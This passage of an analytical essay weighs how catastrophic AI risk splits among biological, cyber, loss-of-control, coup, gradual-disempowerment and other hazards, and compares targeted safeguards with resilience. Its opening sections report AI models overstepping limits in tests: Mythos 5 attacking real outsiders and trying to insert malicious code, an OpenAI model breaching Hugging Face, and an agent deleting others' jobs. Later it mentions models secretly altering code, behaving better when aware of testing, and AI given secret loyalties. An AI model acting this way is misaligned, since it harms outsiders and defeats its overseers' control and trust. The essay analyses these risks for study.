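In the exercise that changed the rating, models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately gave them internet access, and Mythos 5 ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. The institute says no harm resulted.

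Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%. Only one of the 79 runs with other models produced them. In October, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that it had replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. So confusion about what was real cannot fully explain the attacks.

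The test is good evidence that Mythos 5 tended to cross clear limits to finish a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two alignment problems behind this incident and several others: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither requires a desire for power. A model that breaks rules to win an exercise might stop once it has won. A takeover would require it to keep control of much larger resources against determined opposition, and the test provides no direct evidence about that.

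Newer Claude models attacked less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. If they behave better only because they recognize a test, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

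The 21% (nine in 43) also can't be used to estimate how often the model would misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests that an outside partner had set up incorrectly. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar, so four in 481 million would be an equally misleading estimate.

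The search also casts doubt on Anthropic's ability to notice sabotage. Mowshowitz points out that the company did not notice the first three of these cases until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

### The OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face

In one of those events, an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face. Mowshowitz thinks one could call the breach itself intentional, but that most of the harm in the wider episode was incidental. The harm included damage to OpenAI's training process and, in effect, to its safety research. Anthropic's threat model covers only harm that a model causes on purpose, so it would leave out much of this.

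The breach shows that models from more than one company are prone to acting outside authorized limits. It also shows that a model can harm outsiders before its release, when safeguards on public use offer no protection. Anthropic became less confident in its argument that severe misalignment would be unlikely without deliberate training for it. But OpenAI evidently could still stop its model, since it paused training afterwards. Neither the breach nor the Mythos 5 test shows whether a more capable model with the same tendencies would resist correction.

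METR's study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 gives some idea of how far such incidents are from a catastrophe. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, which is AI running without authorization, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. Those agents predate Mythos 5, so later models may be closer to being able to do that.

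### How the definition changes the share

If loss of control means that people cannot correct or stop an AI system, neither incident quite qualifies. They count only under a wider definition, such as one that covers any serious action a model takes against its developer's intentions. Some definitions are even wider and include cases where people slowly hand over decisions to AI systems that never disobey.

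Even one company's definition can change within months. In October 2025, Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* assessed "sabotage risk" and rated it very low. In February 2026, Anthropic used a broader description that included "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. By April it had excluded honest mistakes, and it called the risk very low but higher than for earlier models. The ratings therefore don't all measure the same thing.

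It can also be impossible to tell afterwards whether an AI committed sabotage or made a mistake. At Anthropic, an AI agent deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but lacks the records to confirm this. Whether the deletion falls within the threat model depends on what the agent intended.

The next table uses invented figures to show how much the definition matters. The total expected deaths from all AI catastrophes stay at 100,000 throughout.

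| What counts as loss of control | Expected deaths | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take control and resist correction | 20,000 | 20% |
| The above, plus other catastrophes that misaligned systems cause, such as releasing a pathogen | 30,000 | 30% |
| All of these, plus disasters from honest mistakes by AI in high-stakes work | 40,000 | 40% |
| All of these, plus harm from gradually handing decisions to AI until people cannot take them back | 65,000 | 65% |

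The total risk is the same in every row, but loss of control's share of it rises from a fifth to almost two thirds as the definition widens. Under the widest definition, loss of control dominates partly because of how it is defined. As AI systems do more of the world's work, more disasters will involve an AI system that did something its owners did not want, and a wide enough category could include nearly all of them.

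The definition should also match the safeguard. Tests of whether a model tries to escape its developer's computers are mainly relevant to the first two rows, which contain less than half of the deaths in the last row. Using the 65% figure to justify spending on those tests would greatly exaggerate their potential benefit. Narrow definitions, on the other hand, leave out part of the risk. METR's study excluded the indirect undermining of human control, so its findings on rogue deployments don't measure how large that part is.

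### Whether alignment work is a targeted safeguard

Some measures target loss of control specifically, such as tests for whether a model can copy itself or evade shutdown. Alignment training, which tries to make a model behave as its developers intend, has much broader effects. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put leading models in simulated high-stakes jobs and found that some secretly changed code, while others helped users commit fraud. Training models to be more honest could reduce both problems, though only the first looks like the beginning of a loss of control.

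The same is true of weapons. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that when Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 would itself behave dangerously, it also found that the model sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help with chemical weapons. A model that reliably refused such requests would also reduce the risk of misuse. Monitoring likewise addresses both kinds of risk, as with the measures OpenAI took over Astra.

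These wider benefits make the case for alignment work less dependent on the claim that loss of control dominates. Suppose loss of control accounts for 50,000 expected deaths and AI-assisted biological attacks for 100,000. If alignment work reduced the first by 10% and the second by 5%, it would prevent 5,000 expected deaths in each domain, so half of its value would come from reducing biological risk, even if loss of control was the reason for doing it.

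Alignment work prevents harm only by changing how the trained AI systems behave, so it doesn't provide general resilience either. It does nothing about a natural pandemic or a model whose users have removed its restrictions, and it can't replace measures that help society recover from a disaster, such as vaccines and backup power.

Alignment's effect on misuse also depends on whose intentions the model follows. A model that obeyed every user would be under human control but would help a terrorist who asked for a pathogen. Developers can train models to refuse such users, but a government or company that controls the training can choose which orders the model will obey. Alignment may not prevent people from gradually handing decisions over to AI either, since every system could do what its owner asked while people as a whole lost the ability to change course.

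## Seizure of power, gradual disempowerment and unforeseen hazards

AI could cause a catastrophe even if nobody made a pathogen or attacked a network and every AI system obeyed its owner. For example, a president could use obedient systems to end elections, or two nuclear powers could go to war over who gets superintelligence first. Biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks dominate only if the combined risk from all other hazards, including those nobody has thought of, is small by comparison.

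There are good reasons to expect biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks to dominate catastrophic AI risk. Most other harms build up slowly enough for people to correct them, as Karnofsky argued about fraud. Many, such as biased hiring, never produce a single event large enough to count as a catastrophe. Some would have their worst effects through one of the three domains, so a safeguard such as DNA screening might still prevent the deaths.

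This defence works well for fraud and fairly well for unemployment, but badly for a coup. A coup can be over in a day, is hard to reverse, and doesn't require a pathogen or a hacked network.

### Coups with few accomplices

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) assess the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They consider this risk about as important as AI takeover. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt it.

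Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers must fight and civil servants must carry out orders, and any of them may refuse, leak the plan or join the other side. AI systems that surpassed top human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking could do much of this work instead. A leader could then replace staff with systems personally loyal to that leader. Someone who helps build a system could also give it a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden until an army or a government relied on it. Or a few people could have sole use of the most capable systems and outplan everyone else.

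A little arithmetic shows how much the number of accomplices matters. Suppose a plot needs 200 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The plot then has less than a 2% chance of staying secret. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is 82%. (People's choices are not really independent. A soldier who expects others to refuse is more likely to refuse too, which makes a large conspiracy even more fragile.)

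Filters against misuse do little to prevent such a coup, because they are meant to stop outsiders, and these plotters would decide what the filters block. The coup also wouldn't count as loss of control, at least when the AI systems do what the people in charge of them want. Better alignment could even help the plotters by making their systems more dependable. Secret loyalties are a partial exception. A government whose weapons obeyed an engineer at the supplier would have lost control of them, and tests for hidden behaviour might reveal the problem. But a person would still have planned it, and a test designed to find goals a model developed by itself could miss a goal that somebody had installed.

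Automated armies would make coups easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists foreign enemies, employees of the companies that build these armies, and sitting politicians as possible plotters. It also points out that a cyberattack could be especially attractive to an enemy, since it could disable an automated army and give the attacker control of it. Unlike such an attack, a sitting president's order to the army to seize power would fall outside the cyber domain.

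Power could also become concentrated without violence. The same work considers two groups on the same path of economic growth, with one a year ahead. If economies grow by 3% a year, the leader's economy is 3% larger than the other's. If AI made economies double every year, the leader's would be twice as large, and if they doubled every three months, it would be 16 times as large. A temporary lead that hardly matters at today's growth rates could then be enough for one group to dominate permanently.

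### Engineers, citizens and everyone who would lose

In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) doubts that a ruler could use AI to do without subordinates, an argument developed with security specialist Bruce Schneier. Autocrats have long had to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, because a capable general is well placed to start a coup. Gunitsky argues that AI would leave the ruler with a similar problem, because a few engineers would have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge that work. Those engineers could hide a threat or delay a warning while they made a deal with a rival.

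Officials have also resisted being watched. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement or nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Most autocracies would also have to rent their best AI from abroad. In June 2026, an American export order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the end of the month.

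This is a good objection to the idea that AI would make dictators secure, but a weaker one to the idea that it would make coups easier. A ruler who depends on 20 engineers faces fewer people who might refuse than one who depends on 200,000 soldiers, and the engineers might seize power too. Gunitsky also assumes that AI systems will need such engineers for the foreseeable future, while mentioning a prominent AI researcher who expects full autonomy soon. METR found that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, which is a reason not to rely on that assumption.

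In Qureshi's account of an interview about the risk, Hadshar says the strongest objection is a different one, that almost everyone would lose if a tiny group took control, including some members of today's elites and the staff of AI companies that are behind. Together they would form a very large coalition of potential opponents. Hadshar worries that they might not act in time, because people who have lost their economic importance have less power to resist, and people who no longer know what to believe may not notice what is happening.

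AI can help that coalition as well. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) describes AI as a crucial tool of repression but notes that activists also use it to organize and to expose corruption. How much this helps depends on who has the best models. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* observes that Project Glasswing left one private company, Anthropic, to decide which infrastructure deserved protection and whom to trust. The author thinks the company has behaved responsibly so far. Still, withholding a dangerous model from the public is a sensible precaution against biological and cyber attacks, but it also leaves more power with the people who control the model.

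### How likely a seizure of power is, and how bad

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives the most detailed published estimate, a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Scenarios in which a national leader takes part make up most of the 23%. In the two likeliest, an authoritarian state gets ahead of democratic countries in AI, or an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a government account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and stop it.

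These figures combine intuition with a simple model that itself depends on intuition. They also assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. If each of those had an independent 50% chance, the combined probability of a seizure by this route would be about 6%. That is close to the 5% that LEAP's experts gave for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. (The 18% that the MIT panel gave to power centralization covers a much wider range of outcomes by 2030.)

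The size of the harm is harder to judge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that concentrated power isn't automatically a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one should explain how the power becomes harmful and why people fail to correct it. Davidson and colleagues answer the second question by arguing that the people who would normally correct a tyrant are the ones the tyrant no longer needs. How the power would become harmful remains unclear, since a small group might rule badly or might rule tolerably for a while.

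If such a regime killed 50 million people on average, roughly the scale of the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century, a 6% chance of one would mean 3 million expected deaths this century. The biologists' influenza scenario, continued for a century at the same rate, would add 19 million. Seizure of power would then account for about 14% of the two risks combined. Someone who considers permanent dictatorship as bad as 200 million deaths would put the share at 39%. Both shares are large enough to matter, and they differ mostly because of a value judgment about how bad permanent dictatorship is.

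### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of society without a coup or any rebellion by AI systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the argument in six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
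3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying, for instance.
6. If enough systems drift away from human interests together, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may eventually struggle even to survive.

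The second step is the most original. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of it. Companies serve people largely because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. Governments also depend on people, as taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Earlier regimes could treat their people terribly, but they still needed them and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs.

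Gradual disempowerment might not look like a disaster at first. If the economy grew tenfold while workers' share of income fell from 60% to 6%, they would earn as much as before, but their share of economic influence would be a tenth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse scenario, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and ordinary people could not afford necessities even though the economy was richer than ever.

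The third and sixth steps seem the most open to doubt. Pensioners do little paid work but have plenty of political influence. Voters who lost their jobs could still tax the owners of AI systems, or own shares in them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that such arrangements have existed only in societies that needed most adults to work, so they are weak evidence about a society that does not. That is true, but it also means there is no evidence that the arrangements would fail.

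*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't deal with these problems as they emerge. By the time a coup or an AI takeover becomes apparent, it may be too late to stop, but a slow decline should leave time to respond. The author guesses that at least some outcomes of this kind are about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The post also argues that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily bad, because well-aligned systems could make wiser choices than selfish and fallible people, and might even increase people's effective control.

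One of the paper's authors answered a similar objection in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, arguing that people might still fail to act together even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative. For example, if several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats' clever threats and commitments might make a settlement harder to reach. The author was not certain of this, and thought the crucial question was whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

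Jedlička (2026) goes further in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting on sociological grounds that the theory includes only feedback that makes the danger worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, form movements and resist. They shaped the effects of past weapons and industries by deciding whether and how to use them. This objection is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken the resistance. But Jedlička is right that the society they describe slides towards disaster with little resistance.

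Much of this dispute is about whether people become less able to reverse a harmful trend as it continues. A slow harm is less worrying only if people can still respond to it later. If they have a 20% chance each year of reversing the trend, the chance that it lasts 20 years is about 1%, and slow harms deserve the low priority they usually get. But if each year of the trend cuts that yearly chance by a fifth, because the people who would reverse it are losing money and influence, the chance that it lasts 20 years rises to 35%. By then, the yearly chance of reversing it is about 0.3%.

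Jedlička instead expects serious social conflict, possibly before advanced AI arrives, because people will act on what they believe is coming. A bank can fail in a similar way when its customers wrongly believe that it is failing. If Jedlička is right, gradual disempowerment is less likely than its proponents think, but some of the risk shifts to unrest and war.

Chin classifies gradual disempowerment as gradual loss of control, so someone could include it in the three domains and count it as further evidence that they dominate. But it would need different safeguards from other loss-of-control risks. Chin concludes that most of the work would have to happen outside the AI systems, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can meet their needs. Testing whether a model evades shutdown does not help people who lose their jobs to models that follow instructions. Persuasion,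 which OpenAI no longer includes on its main list, could also speed up disempowerment.

### Accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts the usual "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes disaster directly, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event sets off a collapse from which it cannot recover.

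The argument draws on research on complex systems and has four stages. First, AI systems cause local disturbances, such as a trading error or a wave of false news. These disturbances then spread through connections between markets, governments and armed forces. They amplify one another, as when citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. Finally, the whole system reaches a threshold beyond which a small shock has enormous effects.

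Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of global wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Propaganda and surveillance have destroyed trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments busy with their own emergencies fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

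The hypothesis is that a modest shock could be enough once accumulated damage has made society fragile. The scenario does not illustrate this very well, because its shock leaves billions of people without electricity, which would be a catastrophe in a healthy society too. Even GovAI's much smaller blackout would be extremely hard to coordinate.

Kasirzadeh responds to two other objections. The first is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. However, the pandemic also showed that a highly connected world could absorb millions of deaths without collapsing. The second objection is that nobody can predict how so many small effects will combine. Kasirzadeh considers the model's complexity an advantage because it directs attention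 to warning signs that a simpler theory would miss, and she recommends testing it with computer simulations. Until someone tests it, the hypothesis describes a possible route to catastrophe without indicating how likely it is.

It does expose a problem with dividing risk into shares. Suppose society has a 10% chance of becoming fragile, a major cyberattack has an independent 10% chance of happening, and civilization collapses only if both occur. The chance of collapse is then 1%, and halving either risk reduces it to 0.5%. Someone who sorts catastrophes by their trigger would assign the whole 1% to cyberattack and nothing to the slow harms, even though preventing the fragility would be as valuable as preventing the attack. The third part of the defence, that other hazards do the most harm through the three domains, is therefore correct about the trigger but doesn't show that the other hazards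 are unimportant.

### War between nuclear powers

Several company policies cover nuclear weapons, but only the risk that AI helps someone build one. AI could also make a country more likely to use the nuclear weapons it already has. A government might attack a rival that seemed about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI. AI could help one country find another's submarines and mobile missiles, which would tempt the threatened side to fire first in a crisis. Faster analysis could also leave leaders with less time to question a false warning.

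Even a modest effect of AI on nuclear risk could matter, because that risk is already large. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. If AI raised that chance by a quarter, a figure invented for illustration, it would add one percentage point, or about 8 million expected deaths. That one point is nearly half of the 2.1% the superforecasters gave to AI as a separate threat. AI might instead reduce nuclear risk, for example by improving warning systems or helping to verify treaties.

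Governments can correct some of this. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement addresses the possibility that a machine orders a launch, but it doesn't stop a frightened president from ordering one because of an AI system's faulty analysis.

### Toby Ord's entry for the unforeseen

A sum over known hazards still leaves out those that nobody has identified. The philosopher Toby Ord is one of the few people to have given them a number. A table in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the chance that various threats will cause an existential catastrophe within a century:

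| Threat | Chance in the next century | Share of the summed entries |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 53% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 18% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 18% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 11% |
| Everything else, including nuclear war and climate change | About 1 in 300 | 2% |

The "unforeseen" and "other" entries together make up about 28% of the sum. *Critical Review of The Precipice* describes the same pattern using Ord's overall estimate of one in six (about 17%), which is slightly lower than the sum of the entries. Of those 17 percentage points, about ten come from AI and three from engineered pandemics, and most of the rest come from the "unforeseen" and "other" entries.

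AI and engineered pandemics dominate Ord's estimates, with about 70% of the total risk, but he rates unforeseen hazards alone as high as engineered pandemics. These estimates are only partly relevant to AI risk. The table covers all existential risk, so an unforeseen catastrophe or an engineered pandemic might have nothing to do with AI. The threshold also excludes almost every disaster that people could recover from. The AI entry covers only unaligned systems, so an AI-enabled dictatorship would have to be counted under another entry.

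Ord asks readers not to treat his numbers as precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his explanation that they are meant only "to show the right order of magnitude". The two categories' combined share would be 54% if together they were three times as likely as Ord thought, and 12% if they were a third as likely.

Ord's figure for unforeseen risks may be too high, because smaller disasters usually outnumber larger ones. If unknown technologies had a 3% chance per century of ending civilization, we might expect to have seen some that killed a few million people. But the dangerous technologies may not exist yet. Neither argument is conclusive, but AI strengthens the second. If AI speeds up research, people will have less time to learn how a new technology can go wrong before the next one arrives.

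### Adding up small hazards

Many unlikely hazards can matter together even if none of them matters alone. Suppose the three main domains have a combined 7% chance of causing a catastrophe, and 30 other hazards could each cause one of the same size. The next table shows how much these other hazards add to the risk.

| Chance of each other hazard | All 30 together | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
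| 0.1% | 3% | 30% |
| 0.03% | 0.9% | 11% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 4% |

A policy that covers only the three domains misses almost a third of the risk in the first row and hardly any in the last. The difference depends on whether a typical hazard has a chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and people cannot estimate such small probabilities directly. If these are chances per century, the probability of a century without any of the 30 catastrophes is 97% in the first case and 99.7% in the last, so living through such a century would be almost no evidence of which case we are in.

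The number 30 is also arbitrary. The MIT repository has 24 risks, and another team might have listed 100. Dividing each hazard into ten parts should leave the total probability unchanged, because each part should get a tenth of the original. But if an expert gives 0.1% to anything that seems unlikely, 30 broad hazards add up to 3% and 300 narrow ones add up to 30%, so the tail can look large just because the list is long.

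If catastrophes in the tail were on average a tenth as bad as those in the three main domains, their share of the risk would fall from 30% to 4%, even if each had a 0.1% chance of happening. This difference in severity may be the best remaining argument that the three domains dominate. Pathogens reproduce and a hostile AI system could resist correction, but an arbitrary hazard from the tail probably does neither. The argument doesn't apply to the two best-studied hazards outside the three domains, because a dictatorship could also resist correction and a nuclear war could kill as many people as a pandemic.

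### When hazards are linked

Correlation between hazards does not change the sum of expected losses, provided that each hazard does the same damage whether or not the others occur, but it can make multiple catastrophes more likely. Suppose each of the 30 hazards has a 0.1% chance. If they are independent, the chance that two or more happen is about 0.04%. Suppose instead that they share a cause, such as a reckless race to build superintelligence, and that the chance of a race is 10%. Each hazard has a 0.91% chance if there is a race and a 0.01% chance if there isn't. The average chance of each hazard is still 0.1%, but two or more catastrophes are about seven times as likely.

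If catastrophes make each other worse, the expected loss is greater than the sum of the separate estimates. A country recovering from a pandemic may be less able to prevent a coup, and one that has just had a coup may handle the next pandemic badly. For extinction risks, the sum is too high, because humanity can go extinct only once and adding the full loss from each risk counts some of the same deaths twice.

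It can be hard to tell which effect is stronger, as with coups and AI takeover. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for misaligned systems to do the same, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. But a group that already held power might also block an AI takeover, so one could partly substitute for the other. Preventing coups would also reduce loss of control if coups make AI takeover easier, but some of the benefit would be lost if coups block it, because an AI takeover might happen instead.

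Because the hazards share a cause, one unexpected AI disaster should also raise our estimates for the other 29. It would be evidence that we live in the world with the reckless race. Someone who treated the hazards as independent would revise only the estimate for the one that had occurred.

### Why unstudied hazards get low numbers

A hazard that nobody has studied has no threat model, no tests and no specialists to argue that it matters. If forecasters consider it at all, they have no basis for any particular estimate, and one near zero seems safe. Companies' risk lists make this worse by requiring an identifiable path to harm, which usually takes research to describe.

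People also tend to underestimate whatever a list leaves out. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to estimate how often a car's failure to start is due to each of several named causes, and how often to "all other problems". When the researchers left out some of the main causes, people moved only part of the missing probability to "other", where all of it belonged, and spread the rest over the causes still listed. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. A panel that considers three named domains and an "other" category may well underestimate "other" in the same way.

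Research can also lower an estimate. The laboratory trial with beginners reduced forecasts of an outbreak, and GovAI's analysis made a catastrophic attack on the power grid look harder than many people had assumed. Researchers tend to start with the hazards that look most dangerous, so those they have skipped are probably smaller on average. A low default number is therefore a reasonable guess about a typical unstudied hazard.

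It is less reasonable to use in a sum, because expected loss depends on the average, not the typical case. Suppose there is a 95% chance that careful study of an unstudied hazard would put its risk at 0.01%, and a 5% chance that it would put it at 2%. The best single guess is 0.01%, but the average is 0.11%. Thirty such hazards would add about 3.3% to the 7% from the main domains, making up almost a third of the total. One or two of them would probably account for nearly all of that added risk, and nobody could say in advance which ones.

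## Dividing effort between targeted safeguards and general resilience

Nobody can build a filter or screening rule for an unidentified hazard, so only general resilience can reduce the expected loss from such hazards. But knowing how much of the expected loss comes from unidentified hazards or from a few dominant domains isn't enough to choose between resilience and targeted safeguards. That also requires an estimate of how much risk each kind of work removes for the same money.

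### The break-even comparison

Suppose a government can spend the same amount on either kind of work. Let s be the targeted domains' share of expected loss, c the fraction of the loss in those domains that safeguards would prevent, and r the fraction of the loss from all hazards that resilience would prevent. Targeted work prevents more if

s × c > r

Suppose, using invented figures, that biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks make up 80% of catastrophic AI risk and that targeted safeguards would halve them. The safeguards would then remove 40% of the total risk. If general resilience would remove 15%, the safeguards are much more effective. But if the three domains make up only 50% of the risk and safeguards would cut that by 30%, safeguards would remove 15% of the total, the same as resilience.

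The formula also gives how much safeguards must reduce risk in the targeted domains to match resilience. If resilience removes 15% of total risk, safeguards must cut the domains' risk by about 19% if those domains hold 80% of the total, and by 30% if they hold 50%. That is a difference of only 11 percentage points. Estimates of what safeguards achieve vary far more. The biologists expected a full package to remove about 89% of the risk that AI had added, but a filter that someone has accidentally switched off removes nothing. For many realistic figures, the choice between safeguards and resilience depends more on whether the safeguards work than on whether a few domains dominate.

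"The same amount" has to include lost benefits as well as spending. Filters on biology questions also block some legitimate science, whereas a stockpile of respirators costs money but blocks no research. The stockpile also saves lives in natural pandemics, but r excludes this benefit because it measures only AI risk. A government that cares about deaths from all causes should therefore value some kinds of resilience more highly than the formula implies.

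### Diminishing returns

The better choice between targeted safeguards and general resilience can change as a government spends more. Suppose three domains hold 80 of 100 points of risk. Successive rounds of targeted spending cut the remaining risk in those domains by 50%, then 40%, then 15%, because the government starts with the most effective measures. A round of resilience spending would cut the total remaining risk, inside and outside those domains, by 15%.

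| Round | Risk left beforehand | Targeted work would remove | Resilience would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 40 | 15 |
| Second | 60 | 16 | 9 |
| Third | 44 | 3.6 | 6.6 |

If the government chooses targeted work in the first two rounds, it cuts the risk in the three domains by 70%, from 80 points to 24. The other hazards still account for 20 points, now about 45% of the remaining risk, so resilience is the better choice for the third round. Even if a few domains dominate the total risk, the next dollar may therefore be better spent on resilience. The gaps between risks in the MIT panel's ranking narrowed similarly once the experts assumed some mitigation.

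Returns on a targeted safeguard don't always diminish from the start. If only half of the companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, an attacker can buy from the other half, so the last companies to join may add more protection than the first. A government that stopped halfway because early results were poor would miss most of the benefit.

Targeted safeguards and general resilience also overlap, because each has less risk left to reduce once the other is in place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. If safeguards halve the threat and resilience cuts the consequences by 20%, the risk falls by 60%, not by the 70% you would get from adding the two cuts.

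### How long a safeguard on a model lasts

Filters and access controls protect against a dangerous capability only while attackers cannot get it elsewhere. Training a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, cites an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. It also cites a company's offer two years later to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

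The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more reliable, since developers can tune their models to public tests. Neither figure measures the gap in biology or hacking specifically.

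This gap makes a safeguard on closed models less valuable than its success against today's users suggests. If a capability would do the same expected harm every year for a decade once anyone could use it, a perfect filter that holds for four months would prevent about 3% of that harm, and one that holds for ten months about 8%. Each new capability starts a new period of protection, so filters on the best models keep some value, but only against the most recent advances.

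Some developers will also ignore the rules or work where there are none. Bernardi and colleagues note that the French company Mistral had released some models without safeguards so that users could test their own. They also expect some countries to remain permissive even if others require safeguards.

Attackers blocked by a safeguard may switch to another kind of attack, but this matters less when the alternatives are much less deadly. Suppose safeguards stop biological attacks that would have caused 50,000 expected deaths. If half of the attackers switch to weapons that are a hundredth as deadly, they cause 250 expected deaths. If half instead find an unfiltered model and continue with the same plan, they cause 25,000. When a domain's weapons are far deadlier than any others, other routes to those weapons are therefore a bigger concern than attackers switching to different ones.

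These limits apply mainly to safeguards on the models themselves, and much less to measures such as DNA screening.

### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They develop the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also published by the Institute. They argue that restricting nuclear weapons was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but that AI has no equivalent. Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading would therefore require ever stricter control over research and publication. If a government relied on such control, one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and society would have no other defences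 ready.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software security. For years, free tools have found flaws in programs at a scale no person could match. Attackers could use these tools, but defenders could too, and they had better access to their own systems. The tools became a standard part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites. The precedent applies reasonably well to cyberattacks but much less well to biology, because vulnerabilities in the human body can't be patched like those in software.

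Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to find useful measures. They take the available AI capabilities as given and look for three later points at which society can intervene. In the case of terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid, these are:

- avoidance: making the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for example through international agreements to track and prosecute attackers
- defence: stopping an attempt from succeeding, for example by using AI to find and patch flaws
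- remedy: limiting the damage afterwards, with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

"Resilience" here means society's capacity to keep adapting by identifying new risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. A stock of vaccines would not help against an AI-driven financial collapse, but an agency that is good at noticing and responding to new problems might.

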